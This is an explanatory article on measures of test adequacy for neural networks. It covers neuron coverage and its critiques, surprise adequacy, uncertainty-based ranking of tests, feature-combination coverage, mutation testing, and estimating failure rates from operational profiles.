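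Other measures compare neurons with each other. *Top-k coverage* counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. *Top-k patterns* counts the different combinations of most active neurons, so the clown could add to the count.

*Sign-sign coverage* resembles testing an "if" statement by changing one condition and checking that the decision changes. For a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next, it requires two tests between which both neurons change sign while the others in the first neuron's layer keep theirs. Measuring it requires comparing tests in pairs, and 10,000 tests make about 50 million pairs. Measures that follow whole paths through a network take even more computation, because the number of paths multiplies with each layer.

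Almost every input can produce a new combination, which is a different problem from saturation. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of top-k patterns rose almost in a straight line as tests were added. Ordinary pictures and pictures altered to cause errors had nearly the same effect, so the number of patterns was little better than the number of tests as a measure of thoroughness.

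### Do tests with higher coverage find more errors?

Pei and colleagues' search found thousands of errors, and its inputs had about 34 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. But the search also rewarded disagreement between several networks, and Pei and colleagues warned that high neuron coverage alone might not cause many errors. They wanted coverage mainly to keep the search from finding the same problem repeatedly.

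Critics soon questioned how much coverage contributed to such results. According to Yan and colleagues, Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that coverage-guided tools probably found errors because they searched for adversarial inputs. That year, Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation between coverage and a network's robustness to such inputs.

Yan and colleagues then tested eight image classifiers on three datasets. They added adversarial pictures to the training data 250 at a time, choosing those that raised coverage most, and retrained each model after each of the ten additions. Coverage rose throughout, but none of their eleven measures of robustness improved or worsened steadily. Most correlations between coverage and robustness were weak.

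This experiment tests whether training on high-coverage pictures makes a better model, so it is only indirect evidence about whether high-coverage tests find more errors. A second experiment tests this more directly by comparing two ways of generating tests. DeepHunter is a coverage-guided tool that makes changes such as rotating or blurring a picture. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does not use coverage and instead calculates which small pixel changes will do most to cause an error. On seven of the eight models, at least 99.8 per cent of PGD's pictures caused errors, compared with 62 to 94 per cent of DeepHunter's. On the eighth, the rates were 94 per cent for DeepHunter and 89 per cent for PGD.

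Yan and colleagues also modified the gradient attack to limit how much each altered picture changed coverage, and the attack still succeeded almost every time. This seems to be stronger evidence against neuron coverage than the weak correlations, because a tester can keep finding errors while the coverage score barely changes.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with an additional dataset of satellite images and a larger network. They confirmed that robustness did not rise steadily with coverage and that gradient attacks found more errors. They also compared retraining on misclassified images that activated new neurons with retraining on misclassified images that did not. If coverage identified especially useful tests, the images that activated new neurons should have produced better models. The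 difference was not statistically significant on any of the eleven measures. The smallest p-value was 0.079, so the experiment does not rule out a small difference.

### What happens when a search pursues coverage?

Harel-Canada and colleagues instead raised coverage deliberately and observed what else changed. They modified two standard attack algorithms to reward activity spread evenly across a layer, and varied the size of the reward, which produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. At a threshold of 0.2, the modification raised neuron coverage by an average of 17 per cent.

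They calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of a test set. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 results for each property:

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation of any strength |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that caused an error | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images looked, by automatic measures | 1 | 44 |
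| How evenly the network's answers were spread across classes | 3 | 21 |

The paper concludes that raising neuron coverage is likely to harm defect detection. But the table's standard is stricter for positive results than for negative ones. Of the correlations between coverage and errors, 2 were strongly positive and 1 was strongly negative. Counting results of any strength, about 23 were positive, 33 were negative and 8 had no value. These figures are good evidence that coverage does not reliably predict errors, but weaker evidence that raising it harms defect detection.

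The method may also explain some of the negative correlations. The attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time on average with no reward for spreading activity, and 35 per cent with the largest reward. An algorithm limited to small changes to a picture will often be worse at causing errors if it also has to spread activity. Testers who collect new photographs don't face this trade-off, so photographs that activate more neurons won't necessarily reveal fewer errors.

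The study counted only successful adversarial attacks as defects, and these are a poor substitute for errors caused by barred sevens or smudged ink. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless, because a simple attempt to raise it can sacrifice other desirable properties.

### Measuring a whole layer

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, think the problem is treating neurons like lines of code. Unlike a line of code, which either runs or does not, a neuron has a continuous output, and an output below the activation threshold can still affect the network's answer. Neurons in a layer also tend to vary together. In a small digit classifier they plotted, pictures of the digit 1 alone saturated neuron coverage for the two neurons shown.

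Their alternative, *Neural Coverage* or NLC, appeared at a leading software engineering conference in 2023. It measures how widely a layer's outputs spread over the test set. The spread of a single neuron is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean output. The covariance of two neurons measures how far they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, NLC is

(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

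where cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j, and cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The network's score is the sum over all its layers.

NLC needs no threshold, which meets one of the eight requirements that Yuan and colleagues set for a coverage measure. The measure should also describe continuous outputs, account for correlations between neurons and need little computation to update when a new test arrives. They report that NLC tracked the diversity of test sets well, and that searches guided by it found more varied errors in more natural-looking inputs.

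Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC measures coverage at all. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. The tester then adds two tests with outputs of +5 and −5, and the variance falls to

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

The larger test set contains every test in the smaller one, and the added tests may reveal new errors, but its score is more than a third lower.

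Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this problem and proposed ignoring any tests that lower the score. The final score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other pair is ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding the other pair raises it to 62.5.

To see how much this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the lowest score was 0.84 to 4.22 per cent below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the gap was 7.46 to 10.42 per cent.

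They found two further weaknesses in the way NLC reduces a network to one number. Adding up the layers lets those with large outputs dominate, and the last layer supplied more than 89 per cent of the total in every case they tested. Adding up the covariances also hides differences in how neurons are related. Consider two layers of three neurons, all with a variance of 4:

| Covariances between neurons | NLC | Determinant |
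|---|---|---|
| First and second 1, second and third 1, first and third 0 | 1.78 | 56 |
| First and second 0, second and third 0, first and third 2 | 1.78 | 48 |

Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant, which reflects the volume that the outputs fill, but acknowledge that it would not solve the other problems. It would also introduce a new problem because the determinant is always zero when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, so it could not rank small test sets on large layers.

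### Which properties does a coverage measure need?

Kim and colleagues' critique relies on three properties:

- *Monotonicity*: adding tests never lowers the score. If X is a subset of Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y).
- *Order independence*: the score is the same however the tester arranges the tests.
- *Boundedness*: the score has a known maximum.

Statement coverage doesn't depend on the order of the tests, never falls as tests are added, and has a maximum. Neuron coverage with a fixed threshold also has these three properties, because a neuron stays covered once a test has activated it. NLC in its original form has only the first. The repaired version's score never falls, but it depends on the order of the tests. Neither version has a maximum.

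Which of these properties matter depends on the tester's goal. Somebody who plans to stop at 90 per cent needs to know what 100 per cent means, and adding a useful test should not push the score below the target. Yuan and colleagues reply that network coverage is not directly comparable to code coverage and that developers should try to make NLC as high as possible. That may be enough for a program that searches for new tests, but developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could be useful in such a search if its score did not fall when tests were added.

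Order independence is the most important property to keep. If shuffling a test set can change its score by 10 per cent, a 5 per cent difference between two test sets means little. A fixed order would make the score repeatable, but the choice of order would still be arbitrary.

It is less clear that a measure of thoroughness should be monotonic if "thorough" means that the tests resemble actual use. Adding 50,000 pictures of the digit 1 to a balanced test set makes it less representative of real cheques, so a measure of representativeness should fall. Such a measure can be useful, but it doesn't show which behaviours the tests have exercised.

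A measure can also have all three properties without being good. For example, a tester could divide the number of tests by 10,000 and cap the result at 1. This score never falls as tests are added, does not depend on their order and has a maximum, but it ignores what the tests contain.

The two groups also disagree about how to evaluate a coverage measure. Yuan and colleagues ranked several test sets in advance and checked whether each measure reproduced the ranking. For example, they assumed that 10,000 real pictures should score higher than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 pictures. They also assumed that ordinary test pictures should score higher than a smaller set of pictures with adversarial changes too weak to alter the model's answers.

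Kim and colleagues object that a set of unusual tests can find many faults while covering little, just as one well-chosen test can expose a bug that a large test suite misses. In a trial with 101 deliberately faulty networks, slightly altered pictures detected 46 and ordinary pictures detected 44. That difference is too small to show that the altered pictures are better, but it does not support the assumption that they are worse. Kim and colleagues do not make this objection to the experiments in which NLC guided a search for errors, which they call properly designed.

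### Coverage in language models

Nearly all of this research used image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models that use the transformer architecture, as current chatbots do. The models, which included BERT, T5 and Llama, had up to 7 billion parameters and were much smaller and older than today's leading systems.

The researchers defined neurons as the outputs of each block's two main components and averaged each output over all the words or word fragments in a text. This gives one value per neuron for each text, but it may hide strong reactions to a single word. Saturation was still a problem, as 5,000 texts gave BERT neuron coverage of 100 per cent at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9 per cent at 0.5.

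To test whether the coverage measures respond to errors, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly. They then added either 5,000 altered versions that it got wrong or 5,000 with similar alterations that left its answers unchanged. For example, changing "medicine" to "medicwne" altered one answer, while changing "How" to "Htow" did not. If coverage responds to errors, adding the versions the model got wrong should raise it more.

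Adding texts the model got wrong raised coverage only slightly more than adding texts it got right. Boundary coverage rose by about 20 percentage points with either group. Across all the measures, the paper's headline figure for the extra coverage from errors is 0.32 per cent, but its text also gives 0.28 per cent, and the changes listed in its results average about 0.23 percentage points. Most of the increase therefore came from adding unfamiliar texts, whether or not the model got them wrong.

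Individual results differed from the average. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the errors raised neuron coverage by 4.1 points in the models that only generate text, such as Llama, while adding the harmless changes raised it by 1.9. But adding any set of errors to the correctly handled texts lowered the original version of NLC, so a tester relying on it would have concluded that thousands of newly discovered errors had made the test set worse.

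The measures were better at recognising variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of real texts with two sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them, one the same size as the real set and one larger. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, coverage ranked the three sets as expected, with the real texts first and the smaller altered set last. Kim and colleagues dispute this kind of ranking, so the result shows that coverage agreed with a plausible idea of diversity rather than with an established fact.

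A simpler test used texts from different classes. Coverage should be lowest for 2,500 texts from one class, higher for 5,000 from the same class, and highest for 5,000 divided equally between two classes. Coverage followed this order in 30 of 33 cases. When texts already have labels, a tester can check their balance by counting the labels. Coverage could be more useful before labelling, to help choose a varied sample when the budget allows only a few hundred texts to be labelled.

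Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the generation of new tests. Their program altered texts at random, for example by substituting synonyms, and kept those that raised coverage for further alteration. The abstract gives the gain over purely random changes as 4.56 per cent and the introduction gives it as 3.35. The detailed results support the first figure, as a difference in percentage points:

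| Measures guiding the search | Adversarial texts among 10,000 generated |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three measures produced about 29 per cent more adversarial texts than random changes did. Neuron coverage alone added only 15, which could easily be due to chance.

Even the larger gain may not come entirely from coverage. The guided program altered some texts several times, and a text with more changes is more likely to confuse a model or lose its original meaning. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of successive changes and the same computing time. Computing time matters because calculating coverage took about four minutes with all three measures on classification tasks and about two hours on tasks such as translation.

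### Is code coverage any better?

Defenders of neuron coverage can reply that critics expect too much of it. Yan and colleagues describe the link between code coverage and software quality as well established, but Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research suggesting that code coverage may not correlate with the number of defects found, and Yang and colleagues mention similar doubts. If testers still find code coverage useful, a weak correlation with errors is not enough reason to reject neuron coverage.

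The evidence against neuron coverage is also narrow. Kim and colleagues point out that studies of network coverage have mostly used adversarial examples, with little attention to natural inputs that a model gets wrong or to mistakes in how developers built and trained it. A measure that does poorly with adversarial examples might do better with these other problems.

But code coverage is useful even without any correlation. A low score shows a specific problem, as a building code violation does in Pezzè and Young's comparison. The tests don't run some lines, so they can't reveal faults in them.

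A similar argument applies to a neuron whose output is exactly zero on every test. Changing its outgoing weights to any values would not affect any test result. This is a real gap in the tests, and a tester could look for a realistic picture that activates the neuron.

The argument fails at thresholds above zero. A neuron with a scaled output of 0.7 may influence every answer, yet it counts as uncovered at a threshold of 0.75. Neuron coverage therefore needs a threshold of zero to identify untested parts of a network as code coverage does for a program, but at that threshold a small set of ordinary pictures may already activate almost every neuron.

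## Do surprise, feature coverage or injected faults measure adequacy better?

Neuron coverage counts all activity above its threshold equally, whether or not the training data produced similar activity. Researchers have proposed other ways to judge a test set. *Surprise adequacy* compares a network's activity on each test with its activity on the training data. *Input distribution coverage* counts combinations of features in the test inputs. *Mutation testing* injects faults into the model and checks whether the tests detect them.

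### Measuring surprise

Kim, Feldt and Yoo argue in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) that a good test should be surprising to a network, but not so surprising that it is irrelevant. To measure surprise, they record an *activation trace*, the list of outputs from a chosen set of neurons for one input. For example, if three neurons output 0.2, 0 and 1.5 for a picture, the picture's trace is the point (0.2, 0, 1.5). The tester records a trace for every training picture, then measures how unusual a new picture's trace is compared with those.

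The density version places a small bell-shaped curve on each training trace and averages the curves to estimate how common traces are at any point. If the estimated density at the new trace is f(x), the surprise is −ln f(x). A density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3, and 0.001 gives 6.9.

The distance version applies only to classifiers. Let x₁ be the training picture with the nearest trace among those that the model puts in the same class as the test picture x. Let x₂ be the training picture nearest to x₁ that the model puts in another class. The surprise is

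distance from x to x₁ / distance from x₁ to x₂

Suppose a test is 2 units from the nearest training trace of its predicted class, and that training trace is 4 units from the nearest trace of another class. The test scores 2/4, or 0.5. A test 6 units from the same training trace would score 1.5.

The comparison needs no label because it uses the model's own prediction. If the digit reader takes a barred seven for a 4, the tester compares the image's trace with those of the training 4s. A large distance would be a warning. But if the chosen neurons barely respond to the bar, the trace may resemble an ordinary 4's, and the score will be low even though the reading is wrong.

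To score a whole test set, the tester divides the range from zero to an upper limit into equal buckets and calculates *surprise coverage*, the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a limit of 2 and four buckets, tests scoring 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.7 fill three buckets, so coverage is 75 per cent. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 buckets. Each test can fill only one, so full coverage requires at least 1,000 tests.

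If the limit is fixed, this score is monotonic, independent of order and bounded, like neuron coverage. However, testers have to choose the limit themselves. A photograph of a traffic sign might have a very high surprise value for an animal classifier without being a useful test of it. The buckets also don't separate inputs by the reason for their surprise, so a smudged 3 and a barred 7 that both have a value of 0.5 fall in the same bucket, which is counted once.

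### Does surprise find errors?

In the original experiments, accuracy fell as the tester included more surprising pictures. Surprise also separated ordinary pictures from adversarial ones, but how well it did so depended on the layer used to measure it. For one attack on a digit reader, the density version of surprise gave a higher score to a random adversarial picture than to a random ordinary one 99.6 per cent of the time when measured at one layer, but only 38 per cent of the time at the last hidden layer, which is worse than guessing.

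Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, repeated part of this work with 100 retrained copies of a digit classifier. The distance version ranked adversarial digits as more surprising than ordinary ones 97 per cent of the time, and digits with more realistic damage, such as altered contrast, 84 per cent of the time. The figures for the density version were 92 and 78 per cent. The density version's result on adversarial digits varied from 88 to 96 per cent between copies, so measuring surprise on a single copy could mislead a tester.

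These figures confirm that surprise can detect altered pictures, but not that it can detect errors, because Weiss and colleagues did not consider whether the model classified each picture correctly. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) had already listed the relationship between surprise and natural errors as a topic for further study.

A much simpler method is to look at the model's own probabilities. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, score each input by

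1 − Σ p²

where the sum covers the probabilities p of all the classes. A model that gives two classes 50 per cent each gets a score of 0.5, and one that gives them 90 and 10 per cent gets 0.18. Testers then label the inputs with the highest scores first. Neuron coverage is poorly suited to this job. With top-k coverage, for example, every single test covers the same number of neurons, so the measure can't rank one above another.

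In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared DeepGini with 38 other ways of ranking tests, using 100 trained models for each of four tasks. An even simpler score, one minus the highest probability, did about as well as DeepGini. The table shows how early each ranking placed the misclassified inputs; higher is better, and a random order would score about 50 per cent. The sets with damage contain both ordinary and damaged inputs.

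| Task | Surprise (distance), ordinary inputs | Simple uncertainty, ordinary inputs | Surprise (distance), with damage | Simple uncertainty, with damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.5% | 98.2% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Clothing | 76.7% | 86.4% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| Small photographs | 61.2% | 70.8% | 57.9% | 68.8% |
| Film reviews | 66.2% | 73.5% | 65.2% | 68.9% |

According to these scores, the average misread digit among the 10,000 ordinary ones came about 180th when ranked by uncertainty and about 750th when ranked by surprise. Ranking by surprise took more than 17 minutes, while ranking by uncertainty took about a second. Most neuron coverage measures did little better than a random order, and some did worse.

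The earlier evidence for DeepGini relied on adversarial images, which favour it. An attack usually stops as soon as a wrong class becomes more probable than the right one. The two classes then have similar probabilities, and DeepGini gives such inputs high priority. DeepGini scored over 98 per cent on a test set with adversarial digits, but 87.8 per cent when Weiss and Tonella used realistic damage.

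Surprise still has some advantages. Its distance-based version clearly beat DeepGini at choosing damaged film reviews for retraining. Ranking by uncertainty also fails when a model is confidently wrong, because it puts those errors last. A ranking helps a tester decide which pictures to label first, but it isn't an adequacy criterion because it doesn't show when to stop, and the first hundred pictures may all show the same problem.

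### Counting combinations of features

Neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time, so it cannot show that a test set lacks a combination of features, such as a clown with a red nose. Input distribution coverage, which Dola and colleagues proposed in 2023, counts combinations of features in the inputs.

The features come from a *variational autoencoder*, a generative model with two parts. The encoder learns to compress each training picture into a few numbers, and the decoder learns to rebuild the picture from them (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, *TEASMA*, 2023). For handwritten digits, *TEASMA* used six of these numbers, or features. One might correspond to the thickness of the stroke and another to its slant, but nobody specifies this in advance, and there is no reliable way to work out what each number means.

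The tester divides each feature into ranges and counts how many combinations of ranges the tests contain. Suppose one feature actually measures a digit's thickness and another its slant, and each has two ranges. A thin upright digit and a thick slanted one cover all four ranges but only two of the four combinations. From the score, the tester would see that the tests include no thin slanted digit and no thick upright one.

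The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Six features with three ranges each have 729 combinations, so testers usually count combinations of only a few features at a time. Six features form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of ranges, which makes 135 targets. A single picture covers 15 of them, one for each pair. With 64 features, as in the autoencoder for photographed house numbers, there would be 2,016 pairs and 18,144 targets.

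The method also filters out pictures that don't resemble the training data before it counts anything. This addresses a weakness of neuron coverage, which nonsense pictures can increase. According to *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), earlier test generators did not check whether their inputs followed the training distribution. But such filters make mistakes. In Riccio and Tonella's experiment, an automatic validator rejected many valid digits.

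The score therefore depends heavily on the autoencoder. Different training pictures or a different number of features would produce different combinations, which could change the score for the same tests. If the bank's training pictures include no barred sevens, nothing trains the autoencoder to learn a feature for the bar. The filter may discard a barred seven, or the encoder may represent it as an ordinary digit. The bank's tests could then cover every combination without including any barred sevens.

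The score also doesn't depend on the model under test. The same pictures get the same score whether the bank is testing a good digit reader or one that always answers "3". This lets testers choose a varied test set before the model exists, but the score can't reveal behaviour peculiar to one model.

### Planting faults in a model

Mutation testing starts from a fault that the tester knows about, like the mistyped threshold in the tax function. In a learned model, there are two places to plant the fault:

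| | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester alters | The finished network | The training code or data |
| Examples | Shuffle a neuron's weights, silence a neuron, duplicate a layer | Change labels, remove data, lower the learning rate |
| Tool | DeepMutation++ | DeepCrime |
| Time in one small experiment | Under 49 minutes | Over 123 hours |

DeepMutation introduced both kinds of mutant in 2018, but its successor, DeepMutation++, alters only finished networks. DeepCrime's alterations come from real faults that developers described on programming websites and in interviews. One gives some training pictures the wrong labels, much like the bug that pairs one picture in fifty with its neighbour's label. The times in the table come from Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, who used a single simple network for handwritten digits. DeepCrime takes so long because it has to train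 every mutant many times.

### When has a test detected a mutant?

For an ordinary program, one changed output is enough to show that a planted fault had an effect. If the original returns a tax of 1,200 and the mutant returns 1,100 for the same income, the fault must have caused the difference.

This reasoning fails for a retrained model, because retraining alone changes some outputs. Suppose two digit classifiers are trained with the same code and data but different random seeds. Each misclassifies 100 of 10,000 digits, and 60 of those digits are the same for both. The second classifier is wrong on 40 digits that the first gets right. The rule for ordinary programs would count each of these 40 digits as detecting a fault, although there is none.

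Altering a trained network avoids retraining, but the result still depends on chance because the tool usually picks neurons or weights at random. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) applied the same alteration twice to one digit-recognition network, and the two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. When they applied it to two networks trained from the same code, the difference was 63 points.

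DeepCrime deals with chance by treating a mutant as a group of models. It trains the original program 20 times and the altered program 20 times, then measures the accuracy of all 40 models on the test set. The tests detect the mutant only if they meet both of these conditions:

- The p-value is below a chosen limit, so random variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation for the difference.
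- The *effect size*, which measures how large the difference is, reaches a chosen minimum.

The second condition is useful because, with enough training runs, even a trivial difference will have a small p-value.

Suppose the 20 original readers average 99.0 per cent and the 20 mutants 98.5, and that accuracy within each group has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The standard error of the difference is 0.1 × √(2/20), or about 0.03 points, so the gap is about 16 standard errors and chance is not a plausible explanation. If the test set contained only clear digits that all 40 models read correctly, both groups would score 100 per cent and the test set would not detect the mutation, which would be a good reason to add harder digits.

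This method requires labels, because the tester has to calculate accuracy. It can also miss a fault that changes which digits the model gets wrong but not how many. If the mutants misread 20 more barred 7s and 20 fewer smudged 3s, their accuracy stays the same.

A test set's *mutation score* depends on how many mutants it detects, but tools calculate it differently. DeepCrime counts only mutants that the training data can detect, since the others may be equivalent to the original. In an example from *MuFF*, the training data detect added noise when it affects at least 30 per cent of the training pictures, but the test set detects it only when it affects at least 50 per cent. The test set's score is therefore (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

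For mutants of finished networks, the choice of formula can matter more than the tests. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with four pictures, showing a 3, a 5, another 3 and a 7. The original reads them all correctly, one mutant misreads the first two, and another misreads all four:

| What the formula counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Mutants that at least one picture detects | 2 of 2, or 1 |
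| Classes affected in each mutant, out of ten digits | 5 of 20, or 0.25 |
| Average share of mutants that each picture detects | 0.75 |

### Do mutants resemble real faults?

Silencing a neuron would be an unusual mistake for a developer to make. In ordinary software, several studies have found that tests that detect mutants also tend to detect real faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, examined whether the same is true of neural networks.

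They collected real bugs that came with both the faulty and the repaired program. They trained each version several times, created mutants from the repaired version, and recorded how often each test input exposed the mutant or the real bug. An input exposes a fault when the repaired model gets it right and the faulty one gets it wrong.

The study compared the results in two ways. Suppose 10 inputs expose a mutant, 20 expose the real bug and 8 expose both. The *coupling strength* is the fraction of inputs exposing the mutant that also expose the bug, which is 8/10, or 0.8. The similarity is the fraction of the 22 inputs exposing either one that expose both, which is 8/22, or about 0.36. It is lower because 12 of the inputs that expose the bug do not expose the mutant. The study used probabilities instead of counts to allow for variation between training runs.

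Mutants made before training resembled the real bugs more closely by both measures, and the advantage did not depend on a few especially good kinds of alteration. This supports DeepCrime's approach, though it shows only that its mutants are more realistic than those made after training. Because mutants made before training take so much computing, the study also recommends finding more realistic ways to alter finished networks.

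The sample of bugs is also unusual, because Ahmed and colleagues left out bugs that crash the program and could use only those they were able to reproduce. They cite an earlier study in which only about 3 per cent of reported deep-learning faults were reproducible. Each DeepCrime mutant contains one mistake, while real faults often combine several. Removing a random share of the training digits also differs considerably from failing to collect any barred sevens.

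One compromise is to generate mutants with little computation but make their behaviour less erratic. MuFF weakens connections between neurons instead of inverting or shuffling them, and repeats each alteration on several trained copies until the average accuracy settles. It generated mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime, and its mutation scores fell further when the researchers removed the difficult tests, leaving only inputs that the model classified confidently. This sensitivity to weaker tests is desirable, but a mutant that weak tests miss may not resemble any mistake a developer would make.

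### Can a mutation score predict how many faults the tests will find?

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues take a different view of realism. They argue that an artificial mutant is still useful if the mutation score predicts how many real faults a test set detects. Their method, TEASMA, learns this relationship separately for each model:

1. It finds the training pictures that the model gets wrong and groups similar ones together. Each group counts as one fault.
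2. It draws many samples of different sizes from the training data. For each sample, it calculates the mutation score and the share of faults detected, meaning the share of groups with at least one picture in the sample.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the second number from the first.
4. It uses the curve to predict the share of faults that a new, unlabelled test set will detect.

They tried this with eight combinations of image classifiers and datasets, using mutants of finished networks. On test data, the predictions were typically off by 9 percentage points. The error rose to 17 points with distance-based surprise coverage in place of the mutation score, and to 18 points with input distribution coverage. Density-based surprise coverage did much worse. For two models, the actual share of detected faults was roughly eight times the prediction.

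The curves differed so much between models that no single target score makes sense. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to detecting about 80 per cent of the faults in a clothing classifier but only about 20 per cent in a house-number reader. For some models, samples that detected almost every fault had surprise coverage below 0.4, so a tester who aimed for full coverage would do a lot of unnecessary work.

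The study reports correlations of 0.98 or higher between the share of faults detected and most of these measures, but the samples varied in size. A larger sample tends to detect more mutants, fill more buckets and include more groups of errors, so the number of tests would probably also correlate strongly with the share of faults detected. Consistent with this, the formula that averages over pictures does not rise with sample size, and its correlation with fault detection was below 0.1 in every case. Comparing test sets of equal size would show more fairly what the scores add.

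The method also assumes that the test data resemble the training data. If the training pictures contain no barred sevens, no group represents the fault of misreading them. When the digit reader misreads one in the test set, TEASMA assigns it to the nearest existing group and so treats the new fault as a known one.

### Running the measures together

Until recently, comparing these measures meant installing a separate research program for each, if its code was available at all. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, have built a tool that runs them through one interface. Besides the model and test inputs, the measures have different requirements:

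| Measure | What else the tester supplies or chooses |
|---|---|
| Simple neuron coverage | Threshold |
| Coverage of ranges seen in training | Training data |
| Surprise, density or distance version | Training data and layers to record |
| Input distribution coverage | A trained autoencoder and the number of features to combine |
| Boundary coverage | Precision of the search and number of points per pair of classes |
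| Mutants of the finished network | Number of mutants |
| Mutants made before training | Training data and list of alterations |

*Boundary coverage* measures how well the tests cover the region where a model's answer changes from one class to another. To find a point near this boundary, a program can take a picture that the reader classifies as a 4 and another that it classifies as a 9, and blend them half and half. If the reader classifies the blend as a 4, the answer changes somewhere between the blend and the 9, so the program blends those two next. It can repeat this until the blend is as close to the boundary as the tester wants. Tests near the boundary may reveal small changes that alter the answer, but they could miss a barred seven that the reader classifies as a 4 with high confidence, because that picture could be far from any boundary.

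ADEPT saves intermediate results, such as activation traces and mutants, so that testers can reuse them. It works only with models in Keras, a common format for neural networks. Kao and colleagues describe the software but don't test which measure works best. A tester can use it to calculate, for example, a neuron coverage of 60 per cent and a mutation score of 0.8 for the same pictures, but those numbers are on different scales, and a higher one doesn't mean the tests are more thorough.

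### Who decides that a measure works?

Testers want an adequacy measure partly because labels are expensive, and most of these scores need no labels for the new tests. But to show that a high score means better tests, researchers have to count the failures the tests find, which requires labels and a definition of failure.

How a study defines a fault can reverse its result. Suppose one test set reveals 40 misread barred sevens, all with the same cause, and another of the same size reveals 10 misreadings with 10 different causes. Weiss and Tonella count every misclassified input as a separate fault, so they would count 40 faults for the first set and 10 for the second. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues count groups of similar errors, so they would count 1 and 10 if the grouping matched the causes. A measure that rates the first set higher would therefore look good only under Weiss and Tonella's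 definition.

Wrong labels can also distort the comparison. If a clear picture of a 1 is labelled 7 and the model confidently answers 1, the study counts the correct answer as an error. A ranking by uncertainty puts that picture near the end, which lowers the ranking's score. A measure that favours strange pictures may score better than it should, because those pictures are more likely to have doubtful labels that disagree with the model.

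*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 studies and still listed the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. More experiments of the same kind may not resolve it if each study uses its own definition of failure.

Researchers who use pairs of faulty and repaired programs, as Ahmed and colleagues did, don't have to infer the fault from a group of similar errors, because the repair identifies it. They still need labels to tell which outputs the fault made wrong, and they can collect only faults that a developer has already noticed and fixed.

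## How much testing on realistic inputs is enough?

An older way to judge whether testing is adequate is by how precisely it estimates the system's failure rate, rather than by neurons, features or planted faults. Testers draw inputs at random from those the system will receive in use, and stop when the estimate is precise enough for the decision they have to make. These tests may leave much of the network unexercised, but that matters little if real inputs rarely reach those parts.

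### Weighting failures by how often they occur

The *operational profile* is the probability with which each kind of input occurs in actual use. The probability of failure is the sum that Pai used for a model's wrong responses:

p = Σ w(x) P(x)

The profile gives P(x), and w(x) is 1 if input x causes what testers count as a failure, such as a wrong amount reaching a customer's account, and 0 otherwise. If testers draw inputs independently from the profile, the share that fail estimates p. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) notes that such conclusions about a released system assume that the profile is accurate.

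*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much measured accuracy depends on the profile. A classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is about 90.7 per cent. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their cat and dog results in that ratio.

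Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. People who ask nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get right answers 87 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent if the proportions were reversed. A profile that lists only topics would miss the effects of wording and layout. The paper cites a study in which format changes that kept a prompt's meaning altered one older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

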